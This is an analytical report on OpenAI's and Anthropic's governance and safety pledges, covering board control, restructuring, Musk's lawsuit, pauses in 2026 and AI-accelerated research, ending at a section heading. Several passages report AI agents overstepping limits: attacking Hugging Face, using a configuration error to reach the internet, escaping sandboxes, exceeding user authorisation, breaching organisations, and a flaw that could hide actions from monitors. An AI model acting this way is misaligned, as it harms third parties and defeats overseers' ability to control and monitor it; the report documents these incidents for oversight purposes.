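DeepMind's founders sold their company and then tried to win back some control, whereas OpenAI's founders started with a nonprofit, which nobody could buy. It had no shareholders and could not pay out profits, and its donors got no claim on future earnings. Its board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation for *The New Yorker*, excerpted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

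Few people donate money on the scale that frontier AI requires. OpenAI says it raised roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit. In March 2026 it raised about 900 times as much in a single funding round, $122 billion according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In between, OpenAI changed its legal form twice, and investors gained each time.

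### A company with a ceiling on profit

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in control. Investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times for its first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion:

| Investor's return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
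|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that without a cap on investors' returns, the company might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. An investor whose return is capped at $1 billion gains nothing from a reckless launch that would raise the uncapped return from $5 billion to $10 billion. But an investor who is due $200 million and hasn't reached the cap wants growth as much as any shareholder does, and most investments never reach a cap of 100 times the original investment.

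Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, which could still dismiss the chief executive. But one director, Holden Karnofsky, thought the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, found notes from the time showing that he voted against the structure. The minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI told the reporters that several employees remember him abstaining.

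The nonprofit also tried to keep AGI out of investors' hands. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) traces what became of that limit in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn that much, however capable they had become. In October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive. They also made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause.

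### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was "to humanity". Although it was about to seek investors, it also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

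OpenAI has never publicly invoked its Charter's promise to help a rival that is close to building AGI. The promise would be hard for anyone else to enforce, because OpenAI judges whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough. Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to act on it arguably came in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". But Altman could believe AGI was near without the Charter requiring OpenAI to help anyone, if OpenAI itself was ahead or if it considered the leading lab careless.

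The 2019 Microsoft deal had weakened the promise years earlier. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman told the reporters he does not remember this. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled in a passage thezvi reproduces.

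Amodei now runs a competitor, and his figure is an exaggeration. Even without a merger, OpenAI could have stopped its own work or lent a safer lab its staff and computers. But a merger would have been the most complete way to help, and Microsoft had a financial reason to prevent it.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission but left out the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A Business Insider article, reposted as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, overstates the change by calling the new text on competition a 180-degree shift. Several labs could pause together under the new wording, which might do more good than one lab joining another. Still, OpenAI had replaced a commitment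 with an expectation. Altman also promised to be transparent about why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but he did not explain this change. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

A change to OpenAI's tax filings attracted more attention than it deserved. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, points out that the word "safely" no longer appeared in the filing for 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that OpenAI had cut almost all of the statement except a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2018 Charter had used nearly the same sentence, and it didn't include "safely" either. The missing promise to help a rival matters more, because keeping that promise would have meant giving up OpenAI's business.

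### November 2023

The board had almost absolute legal power over Altman. The nonprofit controlled the company, its directors could dismiss him as chief executive by majority vote, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a legal say.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show his colleagues why Altman and Greg Brockman should not be running OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz found in the documents an accumulation of alleged deceptions, some about safety requirements, but no single piece of damning evidence. The directors had other reasons to distrust Altman. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before a mandatory safety check was finished. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. The board also discovered that he had privately agreed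 to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to, which in effect gave the two of them the board's power to remove him.

The directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within a week. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to go. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also trusted him, and the board had told them little beyond its view that he had not been consistently candid.

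The board could dismiss an executive, but it could not make researchers stay or Microsoft supply computers. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued their work there, inside a company with no special duty to humanity. This makes the directors' decision to reinstate Altman easier to defend. Under the Charter, OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping others succeed, so directors did not have to save the company in all circumstances. But moving nearly everyone to Microsoft would have served the mission worse than reinstating Altman, at least if a director thought OpenAI's remaining safeguards were worth something.

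The board's legal power depended on the cooperation of employees who owned valuable shares and had another employer waiting. Even a well-prepared board would have faced this problem, though this one arguably handled the dismissal badly. It had not prepared the staff or the investors, and it might have kept more support if it had made its case publicly.

The directors who had opposed Altman then lost their seats, except Adam D'Angelo. Two new directors oversaw an investigation, but the investigators released no written report. Altman said he believed everyone who later joined the board had received an oral briefing. Someone with direct knowledge of the situation told Farrow and Marantz that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

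### What the foundation got in 2025

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for the money back if it did not restructure within two years, as Lovely explains in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*. At the time, OpenAI planned to transfer control from the nonprofit's board to a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the transfer.

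After talks with both, OpenAI completed a milder version on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft 27 percent, but only the foundation appoints the company's board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Delaware's attorney general set out further conditions when she announced that she would not object. Under these conditions, a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

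These powers are much stronger than a 26 percent shareholder would normally have. Their weakness is that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in overruling the company they would mostly be overruling their own decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation has become rich. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks down its holding at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the foundation is now the largest charity in the United States. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, although it had held the new stake for only two months of that year.

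thezvi complains that investors received all their uncapped profits "in exchange for nothing". Whether the nonprofit made a bad trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps added up to $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received everything after that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $120 billion, the nonprofit would have got $20 billion under the caps and would get about $31 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the figures would be $900 billion and $260 billion. The two arrangements break even at about $135 billion.

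The real break-even point is higher because later investors also had caps, and the foundation's share rights complicate the calculation. But the nonprofit clearly gave up most of its claim on the proceeds of an enormous success, the outcome the cap was meant for, in exchange for a larger share of a modest one. That looks like a bad trade to anyone who expects AGI. OpenAI's best answer is that it could not have raised the money to build AGI under the old terms.

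### What the court decided in Musk's case

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused his request to block the restructuring before trial. She called the question of whether his donations had created a charitable trust a "toss-up", since no contract restricted how OpenAI could use them. If they had created one, she wrote, fairness would favour him, because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Lovely quotes lawyers who took her opinion as encouragement for others to sue, but it was preliminary and concerned an injunction.

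The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought damages ($150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal) for OpenAI's nonprofit rather than for himself.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk sued in 2024 and argued that he had understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023.

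The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury had made neither finding. Musk said he would appeal.

Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that a nonprofit may change its purpose only when the old one is defunct. The March of Dimes could take on new work because polio, its original focus, was nearly gone, but nobody has finished making AI safe and beneficial. OpenAI can answer that it has changed the company that pursues its purpose but not the purpose itself. That answer is stronger than it would have been under the original plan, because the foundation has kept formal control. The attorneys general, who unlike Musk had an undisputed right to sue,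 could have tested that answer in court but negotiated conditions instead.

### Broken pledges on safety

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, which was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the real figure was 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She told him the commitment had never been realistic, according to the account thezvi quotes. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

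The two percentages may not be comparable, because OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it already had in 2023, and its total kept growing. But the total would have had to grow at least tenfold to reduce 20 percent to 2. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

According to Tech Brew's summary, the investigation found that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. This does not necessarily end the teams' work, since the researchers can move to other groups. The unkept pledge, which Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool", is more serious evidence of mission drift because people had relied on it when deciding to join or stay at OpenAI.

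In 2018 OpenAI promised to give way to a careful rival. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it loosen its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The argument for the clause is sensible, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model. But if every lab adopts such a clause, the least careful one can end up lowering the standard for all of them.

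### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI broke these pledges, but it also made several decisions in 2026 that probably cost it money. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra*.

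OpenAI put a major training run on hold for two reasons, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack skills in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to far more of its models' tool use. It expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

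OpenAI slowed down while at least one competitor was speeding up, a contrast PYMNTS drew in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI did not announce that it was using the Framework's clause about rivals to avoid the slowdown, so the Framework restrained it when it had a competitive reason to seek an exception.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models run, and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.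 By then it had repaired the flaws, barred internet access and improved its shutdown systems.

Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, reported more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had therefore resumed training on its own judgement that the fixes were good enough.

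In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had hurt its competitive position, but gave no figure for the harm. The pause lasted only 11 days in a programme that takes years, but idle staff and chips are expensive, and a pause of uncertain length is riskier for a company than its eventual duration suggests. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the essay also proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with shared standards so that cautious labs would not fall behind.

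OpenAI had self-interested reasons to respond after its agents attacked another company, since more incidents could have brought lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. Those reasons explain why it had to do something, but they don't explain as well why it stopped its most valuable research.

### A shelved model and a delayed listing

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Shelving the release was a clearer sacrifice than a pause in research, because OpenAI already had a model and a release date. It was also partly ordinary quality control, since businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

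The delay of OpenAI's stock market listing is much weaker evidence. Altman told Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment first, and that it was unacceptable to take a roughly 10 percent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

But since June OpenAI had been leaning towards waiting until 2027 to go public. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report, based on three people involved in the discussions, that advisers were worried about volatile technology shares. Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it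 flexibility. Altman's safety reasons may be sincere, but OpenAI already wanted the delay on financial grounds.

OpenAI's delay in going public may still help its mission, whatever the motive. OpenAI can stop a training run without risking an immediate fall in its share price. By late 2026, though, Anthropic had listed its shares and could raise money in a way that OpenAI could not, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* describes. OpenAI will find it harder to keep delaying if it needs to raise another $122 billion.

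OpenAI's mission therefore still affects what it does, at least when its own models have just alarmed the company. But it is doubtful whether anyone could make OpenAI act on that mission against its executives' wishes. OpenAI announced the 2026 pauses as company decisions, and there is no public sign that the foundation ordered any of them. If Altman had wanted to keep training, the foundation's directors would have had to stop a company whose board most of them also sit on. When directors last tried to overrule him, in 2023, they fired him, but he returned within a week and most of them lost their seats.

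## Has Anthropic's safety mission survived commercial growth?

In 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic splits that kind of power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This arrangement now has to work in a very large business. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier. The company sold shares to the public in November.

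Anthropic still makes sacrifices for its mission, and the most expensive came from a fight with the US government. But it has withdrawn its strongest safety pledge, and there is no public case of the trust overruling the founders.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic set out its five classes of shares in the prospectus it published in October 2026:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
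|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9 percent on most matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1 percent on most matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees | Special matters only | No |

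Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct its 50.1 percent. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders' ordinary shares, which total roughly 13 percent of the company. The Class F share therefore gives them far more votes than their financial stake would.

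The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They do not run the company from day to day, and to halt a release they would have to act through the directors they elect. OpenAI's foundation can halt a release directly, though its directors largely overlap with the company's.

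The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board's safety committee seems similar. Its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They may be good at judging risk in general, but they will depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain what a model can do.

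### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn a lot of money. The four directors whom the trust elected want two more months of testing, and the founders want to launch now. If every director sides with whoever chose them, the dispute might go like this:

1. The trust's directors win the board vote by four to three, and the board tells management to wait.
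2. The founders cannot vote those four directors out. Their 50.1 percent counts in elections for the other seats and on shareholder proposals, but only the trust can remove the directors it elects.
3. If Dario Amodei launched the model anyway, the board could dismiss him, as boards normally can dismiss a chief executive. If one of the four directors wavered, the trust could replace that director.
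4. The founders could try to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven, so any one of them could prevent it. They would also need a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, which excludes Amazon and Google as holders of Class N shares.

The trust is vulnerable at the fourth step. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trust and "neutralize their control rights", and thezvi also concludes that the two groups together can overrule it.

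About 5,300 employees have an estimated $232 billion of equity at stake, an average of $44 million each. But their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most of these votes have given up some of their own gain from a higher share price. The founders have also pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, although a fifth of a stake worth more than $20 billion is still over $4 billion.

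A shareholder vote on dissolution could take longer to arrange than the two-month delay the founders wanted to avoid, but the threat of a vote might be enough to persuade the trust's directors to settle for a two-week delay. The directors would also need the staff to cooperate, as OpenAI's board discovered.

If the founders wanted the delay and investors objected, the founders would be in a much stronger position. Public shareholders could sell, and the falling price would hurt everyone who owned stock, but the shareholders could not outvote Founder LLC. Anthropic warned investors in the draft prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The structure therefore helps cautious founders resist pressure from investors, but it gives the public less protection if the founders themselves become impatient.

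### When few founders remain

The Class F share and the employees' Class E shares expire once most of the founders have left. Ordinary shareholders would then have the deciding vote on general matters, but the trust would still elect most of the board. thezvi expects the trust to in effect run Anthropic from then on.

The board would also split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving staggered three-year terms. An investor would have to win several annual elections, instead of one, to replace them. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards, which helped them resist hostile takeovers but made directors less responsive to shareholders.

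The trustees' knowledge of AI would matter more at that point, because there would be fewer founders to supply it. Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission getting the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but this is a weak fallback because the directors of a public benefit corporation decide for themselves how much profit to give up.

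### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Those biosafety levels are closely related to the P1 to P4 grades in the NIH Guidelines. More capable models required stricter security and controls on use. If the models' capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate.

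Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards the company plans to develop, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

Anthropic's main reason for staying in the race was that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had used the same argument to justify entering the race. It had also found that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements by itself.

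Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so their existence alone cannot explain why the promise stopped being reasonable. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, much as OpenAI's Charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival deserved its help.

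Tying a pause to a lead makes some sense, because a company that is ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. But that company also gives up little by pausing. The original pledge would have worked better if other labs had made the same one and kept it. Instead, OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its own pledge.

### How well the Risk Reports have worked

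Under the new policy, outsiders have to rely more on what Anthropic writes about its models. The Risk Reports cover, among other subjects, automated research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. Such research could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought gave little information about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

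Anthropic expressed more confidence in the public version of the August report than in its own analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

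In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read METR's later findings and the company's policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

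Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised a report on the company's compliance with it. As one of the seven founders, he also helps direct the Class F share and owns more than $20 billion of stock. He may be sincere about safety, and his seniority may help him get his way. But if he has to decide whether a threshold requires an expensive response, he will have a personal stake in the answer.

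### What caution has cost

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to its model Claude Mythos instead of selling it to everyone. Internal tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so hackers could have used it to break into computers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards against certain high-risk work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos remains restricted to selected partners.

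Anthropic gave up general sales of its most powerful model for a couple of months. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company delay the release, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". A company in the lead risks less by waiting. The Mythos decision therefore fits the new scaling policy, but is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

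The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence, because the pressure came from a government with power over the company. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as its own military contracts, because companies that sell to the Pentagon now had a reason to avoid its products.

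The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two different supply-chain laws against Anthropic, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, which led to separate court cases. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the sanctions while it heard Anthropic's challenge. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation it was reviewing was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The August ruling was a substantial victory for Anthropic, but it did not automatically decide the Washington case.

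Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows more clearly than any other decision that it would risk a large loss to keep a limit it had set. It could have avoided the dispute by accepting the terms, as Google did. In February it could not have known that it would win anything in court or that its sales would keep growing, though the damage looks bearable in hindsight.

Despite the refusal, Anthropic does not oppose military AI. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform. Palantir is a defence contractor whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked NPR, "What part of that is AI for humanity?"

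Anthropic could answer that it objects to two uses rather than to defence work, and that a democratic government should have good AI. On those terms, the contract and the refusal are consistent. But Kreps has a point about the company's purpose, because "humanity" includes the people being targeted, and a mission worded so broadly can justify the contract as easily as the refusal.

Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026, after its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It disclosed the breaches in July. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it paused after its models had caused trouble for others, when continuing would have been hard to defend.

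This pause covered only part of Anthropic's training, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it set the company back. Third-quarter revenue rose 47 percent from the quarter before, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), but that mostly reflects models Anthropic had already trained. Any setback would appear in later models, as a delay or weaker performance.

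### AI that builds AI

It is harder to judge how fast Anthropic should move when nothing has just gone wrong. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided its models free for the work.

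METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

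METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR called the guess very uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

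Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

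Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drove the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and admitted that the information was also commercially sensitive. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which were unflattering to Anthropic, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment rather than Anthropic's.

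Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, while METR was still at work. Most of METR's data predates his essay, so its findings give little evidence of what Anthropic did afterwards and do not prove him a hypocrite. The prospectus is harder to reconcile with his call. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. thezvi also reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators but not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

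On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. This can be consistent with the prospectus, because a company may refuse to slow the whole race alone and still hold back a model that it cannot make safe. But automated research makes it harder to be confident of safety and human control, because new models arrive sooner and people have less time to study each one. If the company also believes that its survival depends on automated research, it has a strong reason to judge the risks acceptable.

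### The listing and the bills

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market debut. The company received about $79.4 billion of that before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and existing shareholders got the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock, which generally carries no votes. The public shares closed at $97 on their first day.

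In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could make some investors discount the stock. But Anthropic later raised more than planned, at a price above its original range. Investors may think safety is good for business, or they may not expect the company to make a sacrifice large enough to hurt them.

Legal experts told NPR that a public company may find it harder to make safety decisions that lower its share price, such as delaying a risky model. The founders' voting power protects them from being removed over such a decision, and Amodei argued that the extra money strengthened the company's resolve. More money helps a company survive a pause, but by thezvi's account Anthropic already had plenty. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

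Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That equals about 11 years of revenue at the company's end-of-October rate of $81 billion a year. Around $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers.

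These contracts may limit Anthropic's freedom more than its new shareholders do. The founders can ignore a shareholder who dislikes a pause, but the company would still have to pay for idle chips. Anthropic could afford a delay of a few months with its cash and the proceeds of the listing. It probably could not afford a pause of several years unless it could renegotiate the contracts or keep selling its existing models at a good price.

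## Are the three AI labs open to outside rules?

A lab that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power cannot easily slow down alone. A rule that bound every lab would remove much of that difficulty, and in 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic asked for one. The labs have also been much more active in politics than Genentech or Biogen were. They have argued for and against bills and given outside researchers access, and their executives have put money into elections. Google, which is now responsible for DeepMind, has been less prominent in most of these disputes.

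### How fast the labs reported their agents' break-ins

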